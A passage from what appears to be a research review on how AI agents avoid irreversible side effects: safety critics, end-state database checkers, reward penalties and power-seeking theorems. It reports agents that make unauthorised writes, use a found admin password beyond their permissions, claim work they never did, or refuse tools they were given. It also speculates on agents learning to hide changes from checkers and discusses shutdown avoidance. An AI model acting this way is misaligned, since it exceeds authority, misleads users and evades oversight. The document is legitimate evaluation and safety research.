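and otherwise hands control to the reset policy at once. If a successful reset earns 1 and a failed one earns 0, Q_reset is roughly the probability of getting back. The threshold can then be a direct statement of how sure of its return the agent must be.

In a small grid world, some squares were traps that the agent could escape only through a manual reset. Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut the number of manual resets by 78 per cent, without increasing the number of steps the agent needed to solve the task. In another grid with two equally rewarding goals, the reset policy steered the agent to the one that was not a trap.

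The method also worked in larger simulations. In one, a robot arm pushed a puck and could knock it out of reach. The agent learned somewhat more slowly than an ordinary one but eventually earned the same reward with half as many manual resets. In another, a running robot called a cheetah could fall off a cliff. It needed about a tenth as many manual resets as the ordinary agent and finished with a much higher reward, probably because it spent less of its training stuck at the bottom of the cliff.

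These savings are not guaranteed, because the reset policy has to learn which actions are dangerous and can miss some early on. The algorithm trains several critics, each initialized differently, to estimate its uncertainty. A cautious version stops an action if any critic's estimate of its value is below the threshold, and a bold version stops it only if all the estimates are. *Recovery RL* addresses the same problem by using existing data to learn about dangerous regions before the agent begins its task.

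*Leave no Trace* describes a stricter rule that Moldovan and Abbeel had proposed earlier, in which an action is safe if the agent can still reach every other state after taking it. Using up a spare part that nobody could replace would therefore be unsafe. Moldovan and Abbeel's methods needed exact planning in small problems. *Leave no Trace* requires only a return to the usual starting states, and assumes that the agent can return from at least one of the states with the highest reward.

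Even the weaker requirement can block a useful repair. If visits begin with a broken machine, a permanent repair prevents the agent from returning to the starting state. The reversibility reward failed in Box and Soko-coin for the same reason. The designer could instead define the target as a working machine, but would then have to specify what "working" means, and that description could miss damage. For example, the reset reward for the running robots was high when they stood upright, so a robot that had scratched the floor could still count as fully reset.

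### Critics that look a short way ahead

Robots often have no reliable model with which to simulate a backup policy. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, instead train a critic to predict whether a four-legged robot will stay up for the next H steps. They label each state in past runs according to whether a fall followed within that time. When the critic predicts that a proposed action u⁰ is too risky, a safety shield replaces it with

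$$u^{*} = u^{0} + \frac{\left[c - a^{\top}u^{0}\right]_+}{\lVert a \rVert^2 + \sigma^2/\lambda}\; a$$

The vector a points in the direction in which predicted safety rises fastest. The bracket measures how far the proposed action falls short of the required safety level, and is zero when the action meets that level. The number σ measures disagreement among several copies of the critic, and λ sets how strictly the shield enforces its limit.

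This formula makes the correction smaller when the copies disagree, as they tend to in unfamiliar conditions. Ju and colleagues partly offset this by basing the safety estimate on the most pessimistic copies. They also train the task policy to propose actions that need little correction. This may make the policy less dependent on the shield, but they don't report what happens without it.

The robot trained on flat ground and was tested on flat and uneven ground, with sudden pushes or random errors in its actions. It succeeded more often than a robot with no shield or one whose shield looked only one step ahead. A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, worked best overall. With 50 steps, the robot tended to do worse because the longer prediction was harder to learn and the shield became too cautious. All the tests were in simulation.

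Half a second is enough to detect that a robot is losing its balance, but this critic has no terminal set. A state can be safe for the next 25 steps and still lead to certain failure on the 26th, just as the car could reach a point 10 metres from the wall without hitting anything. The critic updates its prediction as the robot moves, but it may predict failure only after recovery has become impossible.

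*TAIL-Safe* instead judges each action by the lowest safety score expected on the rest of the path. The researchers built a visual simulation of a real robot arm's workspace and ran about 500 disturbed attempts at each task, about 40 per cent of which failed. When the system predicts failure, it adjusts the proposed action in small steps until the predicted score is no longer negative.

On the real arm, the reported success rate rose from 25 to 100 per cent for picking up a candy and from 20 to 100 per cent for moving an object to a bowl. Each rate is for 50 attempts, so the 25 per cent figure can't be exact (it would mean 12.5 successes), but the improvement is still very large. Looking ahead helped most in states that seemed fine at the time but later led to failure. In those states, the monitor separated good attempts from bad ones about three times as well as a score based only on the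 present. Its predictions became unreliable when objects were more than 5 centimetres from where they had been in the demonstrations.

### What counts as unrecoverable

All these methods need a designer to define failure, through a safe set, a margin, a reset reward or labels on past runs. For the legged robot, failure meant falling. *TAIL-Safe* uses three criteria: whether the camera can see the object, whether the object looks familiar, and whether the gripper can grasp it. Knocking over a glass beside the object might not affect any of them. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that margins are often hard to specify outside controlled settings. Distance in metres is a natural margin for a car, but it is much less clear how to measure whether a company's records are close to becoming unusable.

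An agent can meet the requirement while causing slow damage if the state description leaves that damage out. If the model of the machine has no variable for bearing wear, it predicts that the backup controller can run a worn machine forever, so the worn machine belongs to the terminal set. Adding wear as a variable fixes this for a planner with a correct model, because no backup controller can then keep the machine working indefinitely. A learned safety value may still miss the damage. With margins of 1 and −1 and γ = 0.99, the value gives a warning only within 68 steps of a breakdown, so it gives none when the breakdown is 300 steps away.

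A yes-or-no requirement also ignores how much better one acceptable state is than another. Suppose the maintenance agent may finish in any state where the machine can go on producing at least 0.5 units a step. This rules out the shortcut, which leaves an output of zero, but allows both careful work and the takeover. The takeover's extra output after the visit earns nothing, so the agent chooses careful work, which yields 8 units during the visit compared with the takeover's 7. The takeover ranked first when the agent counted the machine's value past the end of the episode.

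But suppose the agent could also do a rushed job, which earns 9 units during the visit and leaves the machine producing 0.6 units a step. The rushed job also meets the requirement, so the agent prefers it, even though the machine loses 0.4 units at every later step. With value carried over at γ = 0.9, careful work would have been worth 18 units and the rushed job 15. The requirement still limits the total damage over many visits, because no visit may leave the output below 0.5. A cost budget that resets at each visit has no such limit. Raising the minimum to 1 would rule out the rushed job, but it would also forbid a necessary repair that made the machine even slightly slower.

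## What do end-state checks catch in language-model agents that use tools?

A language-model agent that uses tools sends commands to other software, such as an email service or a customer database, and most of what it leaves behind is data. A tester can copy that data before the agent starts and after it stops, then compare the copies. The result can count towards the agent's score as soon as the episode ends. It is easy to find out which of a company's records changed this way, but hard to measure how close the records are to becoming unusable.

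Suppose every record has a permanent identifier, or key. Let K₀ and K₁ be the sets of keys before and after the run, and let x₀(k) and x₁(k) be the contents of record k at those times. The differences are

$$\begin{aligned}
\Delta_{\text{added}} &= K_1 \setminus K_0 \\
\Delta_{\text{deleted}} &= K_0 \setminus K_1 \\
\Delta_{\text{changed}} &= \{\, k \in K_0 \cap K_1 : x_0(k) \neq x_1(k) \,\}
\end{aligned}$$

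The checker first looks in these lists for every change the user asked for. This catches agents that claim work they haven't done. In an example from Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job*, an agent tells a hotel guest that it has requested a quiet room, but the special-requests field on the booking is empty. A grader that read only the agent's reply might pass the run. The checker then looks for side effects.

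The checker uses the starting state as its baseline, so it doesn't need the imaginary reference agent used in the gridworld measures. This works because each run has its own copy of the services, which only the agent changes. On a live system, where customers and colleagues also change records, the checker would need another way to identify the agent's changes.

### A calendar task

*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) gives agents 224 tasks on replicas of the office services Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. One task, making arrangements for a stargazing group, takes at least seven calls to the calendar service. The comparison should find the following changes:

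| Request | Expected change |
|---|---|
| Create a calendar for the group | One calendar added |
| Let the co-organiser, Yuki, edit it | One access permission added |
| Schedule a watch party for Saturday at midnight | One event added |
| Set the party's location | The added event has this location |
| Schedule the telescope set-up for Saturday evening, when Oleksandra is free | One event added, at a time when she is free |
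| Delete a cancelled event from the main calendar | One event deleted |

The task's author writes the expected changes as short tests. Each test gives the type of change, the kind of record, conditions on its contents and the number of records that should match. The agent can work in any order. It can create the watch party with its location filled in or add the location later, because both leave one new event with the same contents.

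Now suppose the agent also deletes a dental appointment. All the requested changes are present, but no test explains the second deletion. Agent-Diff then gives the run a score of zero, under the rule

$$\text{score} = \mathbb{1}\left[\Delta \setminus \text{cover}(A, F) = \emptyset\right] \times (\text{number of tests passed})$$

Δ contains all the differences, A is the set of tests, and F lists fields to ignore, such as the time of the last update. The first factor is 1 if the tests and the ignored fields account for every difference, and 0 otherwise. A run that passes eight of ten tests but makes one unexpected deletion therefore scores 0 instead of 8.

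The rule treats a stray label as severely as a deleted folder. *ClawsBench* (2026), which uses mock email, calendar and document services, instead gives partial credit and applies safety penalties. Penalties let a designer treat some side effects as worse than others.

### Three definitions of the right end state

AppWorld (Trivedi, Khot and colleagues, 2024) is a simulated world of apps and people for testing agents that write code. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) describes it as the closest earlier benchmark to its own, because AppWorld runs unit tests on the final state and also checks for collateral damage, meaning unexpected changes. Unit tests, which are small programs that each check one property, can accept many different end states as long as each state has the required properties.

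Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2025), in *τ-bench*, compare the whole database with a single correct version. Their agents handle requests from simulated customers of a shop or an airline. Each task comes with a list of the database writes that a correct agent would make, and those writes determine the goal state. The reward is

$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$$

where each factor is 0 or 1. The first is 1 if the final database is identical to the goal database, and the second is 1 if the agent told the customer everything they needed to know. In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. If only one of these is possible, she prefers whichever saves more money, but she wants to know both amounts. The agent passes if its only write is the return and its messages include the figures 54.04 and 41.64.

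According to the τ-bench paper, a run passes only if the final database is identical to the goal database, so a stray change to another customer's order would make it fail. This contradicts the claim by Pysklo and colleagues that τ-bench checks only the target state and does not detect changes to unrelated data. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, audited τ-bench's scoring code and describes the same comparison, which uses hashes (short codes computed from the data).

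The two designs differ in how many end states they accept. τ-bench accepts only one, so Yao and colleagues had to write customer instructions that allowed only one outcome. They ran each shop task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and checked the tasks with low success rates for ambiguities. Agent-Diff's tests can accept any suitable time on Saturday evening and still treat every unexplained change as a side effect.

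A hash mismatch also doesn't show what went wrong. Microsoft's ThinkingBox, a set of 507 business tasks, makes the same kind of comparison but then lists the fields that differ. According to *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), the comparison also detects duplicate records and changes to unrelated objects.

An exact comparison fails an agent that does the right thing if the answer key is wrong. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, original)* page reports that 24 of the 50 airline tasks have known faults in their grading or specification, including incorrect answer keys.

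The checker must also read the database before the agent's final state is overwritten. To work out the goal state, τ-bench's scoring function resets the database, carries out the correct writes and leaves the result in place. τ-bench's own software doesn't read the database again, so its scores are unaffected. Chen used separate software that scored each run after the session had ended, when the database already held the correct solution, so it compared that solution with itself. Over 4,320 runs, it reported a success rate of 94.3 per cent. When Chen replayed the agents' recorded actions on a clean database, the rate was 65.5 per cent, and a different agent scored highest. The robot simulator that returned the state after a reset caused a similar error in training.

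Tasks where the agent should change nothing are hard to grade from the end state alone. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026) gives the example of an agent told to update a record only if nobody else has changed it. If somebody has, the agent should not update it, but an agent that never attempted the task would end with the same database. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) recommends goal states complex enough that trivial changes can't produce them, which isn't possible when the agent should change nothing.

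### Why SABench scores every write

*Task Success Is Not Enough* introduces SABench, a set of 201 email, calendar and support-ticket tasks. SABench checks the final state against the goal and separately checks every write, meaning every successful action that changed something. If W is the set of writes and A the set the user authorised, the violations are

$$W \setminus (A \cup A_{\text{implicit}})$$

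The only bookkeeping the implicit set covers is marking an email as read when the agent has also replied to it, moved it or handled it in a similar way.

In one task, the user asks the agent to answer a client's urgent complaint about a software fault. The ticket system contains an open ticket about the same fault, but the only authorised write is a reply to the client. If the agent replies and then comments on the ticket, it meets the goal but commits a violation. Four of the 11 models tested did this.

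Agent-Diff would also catch the comment, because it is a new record that no test explains. Checking each write gives more information, such as whether a change reached someone outside the organisation and which permission the agent exceeded. It also catches violations that a goal test can miss. For example, a user might ask the agent to forward Alice's email about a plan when Alice has sent two with the same subject. If the agent picks one without knowing which the user meant, it may still pass a test for a forwarded email. The paper's main argument is that permission applies to each step, so a final state that satisfies the request doesn't show that the user allowed every step.

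Each of the 11 models attempted every task once, and 15.2 per cent of the 2,211 runs included unauthorised writes. The rate ranged from 5.5 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9 per cent for Qwen 3.5 Plus, and success rates predicted it poorly. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 both met the goal about 88 per cent of the time, but DeepSeek made unauthorised writes in 23.9 per cent of its runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5 per cent.

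Among runs that met the goal, 12.8 per cent (252 runs) included an unauthorised write. Of these, 192 came from the 45 tasks with ambiguous requests, where the agent should ask a question before changing anything. Those tasks have no goal conditions, so every run of them counts as meeting the goal. Excluding them lowers the figure to 4.1 per cent (60 of 1,477 runs), which is a better estimate of how often an agent completed the task but also made an unauthorised write. The 12.8 per cent mostly reflects agents' failure to ask before making changes.

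Violations were much more common in runs that missed a clear goal, where 85 of 239 included an unauthorised write. A test of the goal alone would fail those runs, but it would not detect the unauthorised writes.

SABench uses a strict standard for which writes count as authorised. If only writes visible outside the organisation count, the overall rate falls from 15.2 to 7.6 per cent. Three people who had not worked on the benchmark judged 106 of the writes without seeing how SABench had classified them. They reached a clear majority on 78 and agreed with SABench on 72 of those. In the other six cases, SABench had flagged a write that most of the judges thought the user had authorised.

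The violation rate was about 22 per cent when the target record belonged to a thread, a recurring series or a group of linked tickets, compared with 9 per cent when it was largely unconnected to other records. The paper treats this as an association rather than a causal effect, because the two groups of tasks also differed in other ways.

On 115 of the tasks, three models received a prompt telling them to ask before writing to anyone outside the organisation or to anything the user hadn't named. Violations fell by 52 to 71 per cent, but success rates also fell, by 13 to 17 percentage points. A score based only on the goal would reflect the drop in success but not the fall in violations, so the less careful agents would score higher.

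### Messages and changes that the agent undoes

A copy of the mailbox will show that an agent emailed the wrong customer, but not what the customer did after reading the email. Deleting the email from the sender's account doesn't take it back. Pysklo and colleagues leave notifications out of their replicas because the agent can't see them, and consider them irrelevant to the evaluation. That is reasonable for testing whether an agent can use a calendar, but an unwanted cancellation notice still affects the person who receives it. SABench records which writes outsiders could see, and about half of the runs with violations included one, but it doesn't estimate how much harm those writes did.

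Comparing the two copies also misses anything the agent changed and then changed back. If the calendar agent moves the dental appointment to Sunday and later restores it, the copies match, even if the dentist received two notices. SABench would detect both moves from the record of the agent's actions. But it collects writes into a set, which ignores repeats, so its formula would count two identical replies to a customer as one authorised write. A comparison of end states would detect the second reply as an extra record.

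The end state may not show how the agent reached it. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could break the shop's rules by processing a return without the customer's confirmation and still pass. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, hid an administrator's password in a table and gave agents accounts with limited permissions. In 24 of 4,032 trials, an agent found the password and used it, mostly to change the database's structure in a way its own account couldn't. Such a change can look exactly like one made with permission. *Callability Is Not Operability* therefore checks separately whether the agent's actions met a safety condition and whether it reached the requested state.

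### Effects outside the copies

The checker can only compare data that the tester copied. UK Government BEIS found a small example while adapting a banking test from a successor to τ-bench. The original code lacked a table for one kind of report, so agents could submit a report that the system never saved. This didn't affect scores, because the table was missing from both the expected and actual databases.

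Backups are a more serious case. Kaya and colleagues report 392 trials with the databases' standard settings that ended in a permanent loss of protected data. In 215 of these, the only loss was a backup copy of the orders table. The shop's application didn't need that copy to run, so a checker that covered only the tables in daily use would have missed the loss. Even a complete comparison would not have settled whether the agent was at fault, because one task required the agent to remove everything that was not on a list, and the list left out the backup.

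An agent's actions can also have effects outside the test environment. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a software package published by one of its models during testing had run on outside systems.

### Harm that appears later

A copy of the database taken when the agent stops shows the data at that moment. Suppose the agent changes a setting so that the database deletes old records after 30 days. All the records are still there when the run ends. If the copy includes settings, the checker finds one changed value and has to predict its effect. If the copy leaves settings out, the agent has no reason to avoid the change, just as the maintenance agent had no reason to spare the bearing.

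Kaya and colleagues used a script, without a model, to apply a list of 22 mistakes to four database systems. Delayed damage was a separate class in the list, but its only example was a built-in expiry setting, which they marked as not applicable to any of the four systems. They did not include a scheduled MySQL command that would delete data later, so they did not measure delayed damage in this part of the study.

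Unlike a simple comparison, their method includes trying to restore the data with the database's own tools after each mistake, and counts only what stays lost. With live agents and standard settings, the share of trials with permanent losses ranged from none of 432 on Cassandra, which saves a snapshot before emptying or deleting a table, to 15 per cent on MySQL and SQLite. The MySQL figure may be too high for a real server, because in the researchers' set-up the original data could not be recovered from the change log. With the minimum backups that the vendors recommend, the researchers recovered all the protected rows lost in the scripted tests.

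The scripted tests repeated the recovery attempt ten minutes after any damage under standard settings, in case the damage had become harder to undo. Ten minutes is far short of a 30-day expiry date. In a replica, a tester could move the clock forward a month and take a third copy, much as a robotics researcher can let a simulation run past its time limit. That copy would show that the records were missing, provided the replica also reproduced the background process that deletes them.

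## Do agents trained on such checks become more careful?

A tester who can list an agent's unrequested changes can also use the list in training. The simplest reward subtracts a fixed amount for each change:

$$R = p - \lambda c$$

Here p is the fraction of the task's tests that the agent passes, c is the number of changes nobody asked for, and λ is the penalty for each change. A stricter rule sets the reward to p if c is zero and to zero otherwise, much as Agent-Diff scores runs.

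### Choosing the penalty

Suppose an agent has to merge duplicate customer records. It can merge every pair with the same surname, which passes all the tests but destroys two unrelated records. It can compare addresses first and make one mistaken change in every five runs, but this takes longer, so it passes only 80 per cent of the tests. It can also do nothing.

| Plan | Tests passed | Unrequested changes | Reward, λ = 0.05 | Reward, λ = 1 | Reward, λ = 5 |
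|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge by surname | 1.0 | 2 | 0.90 | −1.00 | −9.00 |
| Compare addresses | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.79 | 0.60 | −0.20 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Merging by surname earns the most if λ is below about 0.11, careful work earns the most between that value and 4, and doing nothing earns the most above 4. These figures describe a fairly skilled agent. Early in training, careful work might pass only 10 per cent of the tests and cause a stray change in half of its runs. Doing nothing then earns more than careful work at any penalty above 0.2, so a penalty of 1 would suit the skilled agent but teach the beginner to stop working. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) gives a similar warning about penalties for any tool use. If such penalties are strong from the start, a model may learn to avoid tools instead of learning when they help.

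Under the all-or-nothing rule, no plan earns less than zero, so doing nothing can't be strictly the best plan. Careful work earns 0.64 under this rule if mistakes are equally likely in good runs and bad ones. But once the agent has made a stray change that it can't undo, making more doesn't lower its reward.

### Training on AppWorld

*Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents* (2025) describes how a 32-billion-parameter model learned to use the apps in AppWorld by trial and error. Its reward was the fraction of unit tests that passed at the end of the episode, and these tests included a check for changes the task didn't require. The trained agent beat one based on OpenAI's much larger o1 model by 9 percentage points. It also learned to consult the apps' documentation, avoid unwarranted assumptions and recover from setbacks.

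These habits sound like care, but the main results don't include a separate figure for collateral damage. Completion rates do limit how common it can be, because AppWorld counts a task as complete only if every test passes. In *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026), a smaller model trained only on outcomes completed 86.9 per cent of the standard test tasks and 67.6 per cent of a harder set. At most 13.1 and 32.4 per cent of those tasks, respectively, can have involved damage that the tests detect. The true figures could be much lower, and without the damage rate before training, it is impossible to tell how much training reduced it.

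Using the fraction of tests passed as the reward also weakens the penalty for damage. If one of n tests covers unrequested changes, failing it lowers the reward by 1/n, no matter how many records the agent destroys. In the merging example, the surname shortcut fails only that test and earns (n − 1)/n, while careful work earns 0.8 on average, so the shortcut earns more when there are more than five tests.

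Side effects need to be measured separately because they can get worse while the task score rises. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that learned to use tools through reinforcement learning. Its reward rose steadily, but it also invented tool calls more often when it had no tools or only irrelevant ones.

### Penalising single actions

*RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) comes closest to training language-model agents directly on penalties for side effects. Its method penalises harmful actions instead of comparing two copies of the data. A program checks each action against fixed rules and penalises the text of any command that breaks one, such as a command that deletes a whole directory. The program also gives credit for required precautions, and the agent still receives its usual reward for completing the task.

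They use group relative policy optimisation, so a model learns only from differences between attempts at the same task. If O is an attempt's outcome score, Φ its score under the rules and β the weight on the rules, the variance of the total reward within a group is

$$\text{Var}(R) = \text{Var}(O) + \beta^2\,\text{Var}(\Phi) + 2\beta\,\text{Cov}(O, \Phi)$$

When every attempt in a group fails, O is the same for all of them, so only the middle term remains. A model trained on outcomes alone would learn nothing from that group, but with the rules it can still learn from the difference between a failed attempt that deleted files and one that did not.

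Li and Shi tested this on TerminalBench, a set of tasks in which an agent types commands into a real computer shell. They trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, five times with each reward. Harmful actions fell from 3.71 per episode with the outcome reward alone to 0.66 with the penalty. The penalised agent also issued about three times as many productive commands, so it had not just become passive.

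However, both agents completed only about one task in ten, so the experiment doesn't show whether a competent agent would stay careful. In simpler administration and customer-service tasks, the full method achieved a high success rate with almost no violations. Those tests used new instances of the tasks, but the researchers had still written the agent's rules for that setting. Li and Shi disclose that an AI coding agent ran the experiments and wrote the paper under their direction, which makes independent replication more valuable.

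A reward can only reinforce precautions the agent sometimes takes. In one experiment, the agent had to read an access file and request permission before writing to a protected file. If it skipped either step, the system reported success but changed nothing. The agent never read the access file on its own, and every method based only on rewards scored zero. After training that included a single demonstration, the agent succeeded on all the held-out tasks.

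### Learning from verified examples

EffectWorld, a simulated office with 18 tools, relies on demonstrations throughout. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) labels each tool by whether it only computes something, reads data, makes a correctable change or does something irreversible, such as sending an email. The labels also show which records a tool touches and whether repeating a call would duplicate its effect.

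A checking program replays the agent's calls and uses these labels to test three rules:

- The agent must get the user's confirmation before any irreversible action.
- It must not repeat an action that would create a duplicate, such as sending an email.
- It must read a record before changing it.

A task also fails if the agent changes anything unrelated to the goal.

Kovalenko and Redchych used supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning, so their model learned by imitating examples. They combined 5,976 records of correct office work with about 15,000 public examples of tool use. The checker helped produce and verify the office examples, but the model never received a reward from it.

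With familiar tools, the trained model became much more careful. Qwen3-4B's success rate rose from 52.6 to 99.2 per cent on new office tasks of the kinds it had practised. Before training, it made 94 irreversible calls without confirmation across 498 tasks and changed unrelated records in 10.2 per cent of those tasks. After training, it almost never did either. On a harder set with unfamiliar kinds of office task and distracting extra tools, its success rate rose from 51.7 to 81.5 per cent.

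The harder set also exposed a gap in the training examples. When two contacts had the same first name, no version of the model learned to ask which one the user meant.

### Confirmation in an unfamiliar shop

The most informative test used an online shop whose tools never appeared in training. The records also differed, but the model had to follow the same rules. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B on 547 shop tasks.

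| Training | Success | Irreversible calls without confirmation | Tasks with unrelated changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.4% | 7 | 2.2% |
| Verified examples | 82.6% | 24 | 7.7% |
| Verified examples, with effects shown and some tools renamed | 83.9% | 19 | 5.3% |
| Control: verified examples, then more of the same | 83.7% | 24 | 5.9% |
| Negative examples, unlikelihood | 62.9% | 16 | 20.7% |
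| Negative examples, NPO | 71.3% | 16 | 2.6% |
| Negative examples, DPO | 67.1% | 5 | 1.5% |

The trained model succeeded more often than the untrained one but asked for confirmation less reliably. Different trained versions paid without asking in 13 to 19 of the 28 tasks that involved buying an item, and sometimes paid again when the user complained about the wording of the reply. Kovalenko and Redchych think that the model had learned to associate asking for confirmation with the names of the office tools, because it never saw the labels that marked tools as irreversible. When they added the labels to the tools' descriptions and renamed the tools in a third of the office examples, the share of purchases made after a confirmation rose from 32 to 50 per cent, but the drop in rule violations per task was not statistically significant.

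Three other small models showed the same pattern. After training, their irreversible calls without confirmation rose from 1 to 45, from 2 to 6 and from 2 to 39. Part of this increase may come from greater competence, because the untrained versions completed at most 14 per cent of the shop tasks and so probably attempted fewer purchases. That explanation fits Qwen3-4B less well, because before training it already completed almost three-quarters of the tasks and usually asked for confirmation first.

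The last three rows of the table show models that also trained on negative examples, each of which paired a good next step with a bad one. Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of the bad step. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) also lowers it but limits how strongly it does so. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of the good step relative to the bad one. The control received the same amount of extra training on good examples alone. None of the three methods beat the control's success rate on either the harder office tasks or the shop tasks.

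In Kovalenko and Redchych's study, the DPO model made 5 irreversible calls without confirmation, compared with the control's 24, and changed unrelated records about a quarter as often. Its success rate was 16.6 points lower. Their conclusion that negative examples added nothing is therefore true of success but not quite of caution. However, the DPO result comes from a single training run, and results can vary widely between runs. A second run of NPO produced 53 unconfirmed calls instead of 16.

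### Doing nothing instead of taking care

In experiments, agents have learned to avoid penalties by not acting. Li and Shi trained a theorem-proving model with a penalty for faulty steps and no reward for success. In all three runs, its success rate fell to almost zero because it could avoid errors by not attempting proofs. Rules that don't fit the task can have the same effect. On airline tasks from τ-bench, generic rules about confirming before a call led a model to stop making risky calls within a few rounds of training.

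Imitation can also teach an agent not to act. Kovalenko and Redchych replaced a tenth of the office tasks with tasks in which the necessary tool was missing and the right answer was to decline. Falcon3-3B, one of the other small models, then almost stopped using the shop's tools, dropping from 6.20 calls per task to 0.01. It broke none of the safety rules there, but its success rate fell from 35.4 to 17.4 per cent. Ranked on safety alone, it would have placed above every version of Qwen3-4B in the table.

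An agent can also complete familiar tasks but refuse others. An early version of Qwen3-4B was trained on public examples that included stock refusals. It completed 99.4 per cent of the familiar office tasks but made no tool call for 374 of the 400 simple requests in a separate test, often claiming not to have the tool it had just been given.

### Hiding a change or undoing it for show

Training on end-state checks might teach a language-model agent to hide its changes. None of these experiments demonstrates this, but the reward would favour it. If the surname shortcut destroys records in a table that the checker doesn't copy, c is zero and the shortcut earns 1 at every value of λ, while careful work never earns more than 0.8. Raising λ only increases the advantage of a hidden change over a detected one. The agent would not need to intend deception, because training would reinforce whichever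 damaging attempts happened to escape the check.

Another conjecture is that agents might learn to undo their mistakes only cosmetically. If the calendar agent moved the dental appointment and then put it back, an end-state comparison would give it full reward despite the notices already sent. Penalising the move itself would lower the agent's reward for the mistake, but the agent would then gain nothing from repairing it, like the agent that left the door open. To encourage both caution and repair, a designer would have to penalise the action and also reward a good end state.

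Requests for confirmation could become a formality too. EffectWorld's simulated user approves every proposal it recognises, even one to act on the wrong record, and the checker counts the action as confirmed. In one run, a trained model couldn't find an email from the person the user had named. It proposed writing to someone else, got automatic approval and sent the message. The model had not learned this from a reward, but Kovalenko and Redchych suggest using the checker as the reward for reinforcement learning. An agent could then earn reward by asking for confirmation, even though nobody considers its requests.

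### The missing comparison

No study described here uses reinforcement learning to train the same model on the same tasks while varying only the penalty for side effects. AppWorld would suit such an experiment. Researchers could train one group of agents with a reward that includes the test for extraneous changes, another without that test, and others with heavier penalties for each change. They would then report task success and collateral damage separately, on apps that none of the agents had used in training.

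The final measurement would need a broader checker than the one used in training, covering extra tables, messages and delayed effects. If damage fell only in the areas the training checker covered, the agents would have learned to satisfy that checker. A fall in the damage measured by the broader checker, with no loss of success on unfamiliar apps, would be much better evidence that the agents had become more careful.

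## When does valuing the end state reward an agent for gaining power?

An agent can leave a machine undamaged and still have taken control of it. In the maintenance example, counting all of the machine's output after the end of the episode gave the takeover the highest total, 22 against 18 for careful work. The designer only wanted to stop the agent from ruining the machine, but counting later output also rewarded the agent for taking control.

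### Why more options usually mean more reward

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* gives a mathematical reason to expect the same thing in many other environments. It measures the power an agent has in state s as

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_R\left[V_R^*(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

V*_R is the highest return the agent could get from s if its reward function were R, and the average runs over many possible reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect. The fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

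Suppose each state has a random reward between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. A switched-off agent stays in one state forever, so its power is 1/2, the average reward of a single state. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two rewards. With nine states to choose from, its power would be 0.9.

The paper proves that keeping options open is the best policy for "most" reward functions. It defines "most" by taking any reward function and shuffling its values among the states in every possible way. If two actions lead to separate regions, and the larger contains a copy of everything the agent could do in the smaller, then at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the larger region as favour the smaller.

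This result holds for every discount factor, but few environments have the exact symmetry it requires. A second theorem applies to more environments but assumes that the agent maximises its average reward over an endless future, which corresponds to γ = 1. A switched-off agent can never reach any other state, so under this theorem most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions favour staying alive, even though few resemble the game's real score.

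An invented example shows what the discount factor does. An agent can switch itself off or enter a corridor that leads to nine rooms, where it can stay in whichever room gives the most reward. If every state has a random reward, the share of reward functions for which switching off is best is

$$P(\text{off}) = 0.5 - 0.4\,\gamma$$

At γ = 0 the agent compares only the off state and the corridor, so each is best half the time. At γ = 0.9 the off state is best 14 per cent of the time. As γ approaches 1, this falls to 10 per cent, because the off state has to be better than all nine rooms.

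A hard time limit has a similar effect. If the agent adds up T steps of reward without discounting, switching off is best for 0.1 + 0.4/T of reward functions, which is 50 per cent when the episode lasts one step and 14 per cent when it lasts ten. A short episode therefore weakens the preference for more options, and carrying value past the end of the episode strengthens it again.

The paper also applies its reasoning to a robot crossing a room with a vase in it. Breaking the vase removes options, so most reward functions favour leaving it whole. An agent that values later options therefore has the same reason to avoid breaking the vase as to avoid the off switch.

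The theorems cover optimal policies in environments with a finite number of fully observable states. Trained agents are rarely optimal. The researchers expect their main conclusions to hold for trained agents too, but have not proved it. They also leave open whether an agent that gains power in this sense takes any from others, though they conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal agents tend to gather resources to the detriment of other agents.

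### What survives Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that these theorems are far from showing that AI systems would disempower humanity. An agent may find power useful without being willing to do anything to get it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank for it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. An argument for catastrophe has to show that an agent would permanently disempower humanity to gain power, and a theorem about avoiding an off state does not. Citing the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, Thorstad adds that disempowering people might even reduce an agent's options, since it would have fewer others to interact with.

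Thorstad also objects to counting reward functions, because an agent acts on the rewards it has, not on shuffled versions of them. Someone who helps an old woman across the street could not easily have been a person who prefers to rob her, even though swapping the rewards for the two acts would turn one set of values into the other. Similarly, training and moral learning may make harmful values unlikely, even if many such values are possible. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, makes the related complaint that the theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design AI systems, whereas the practical question is what will happen given the choices those people make.

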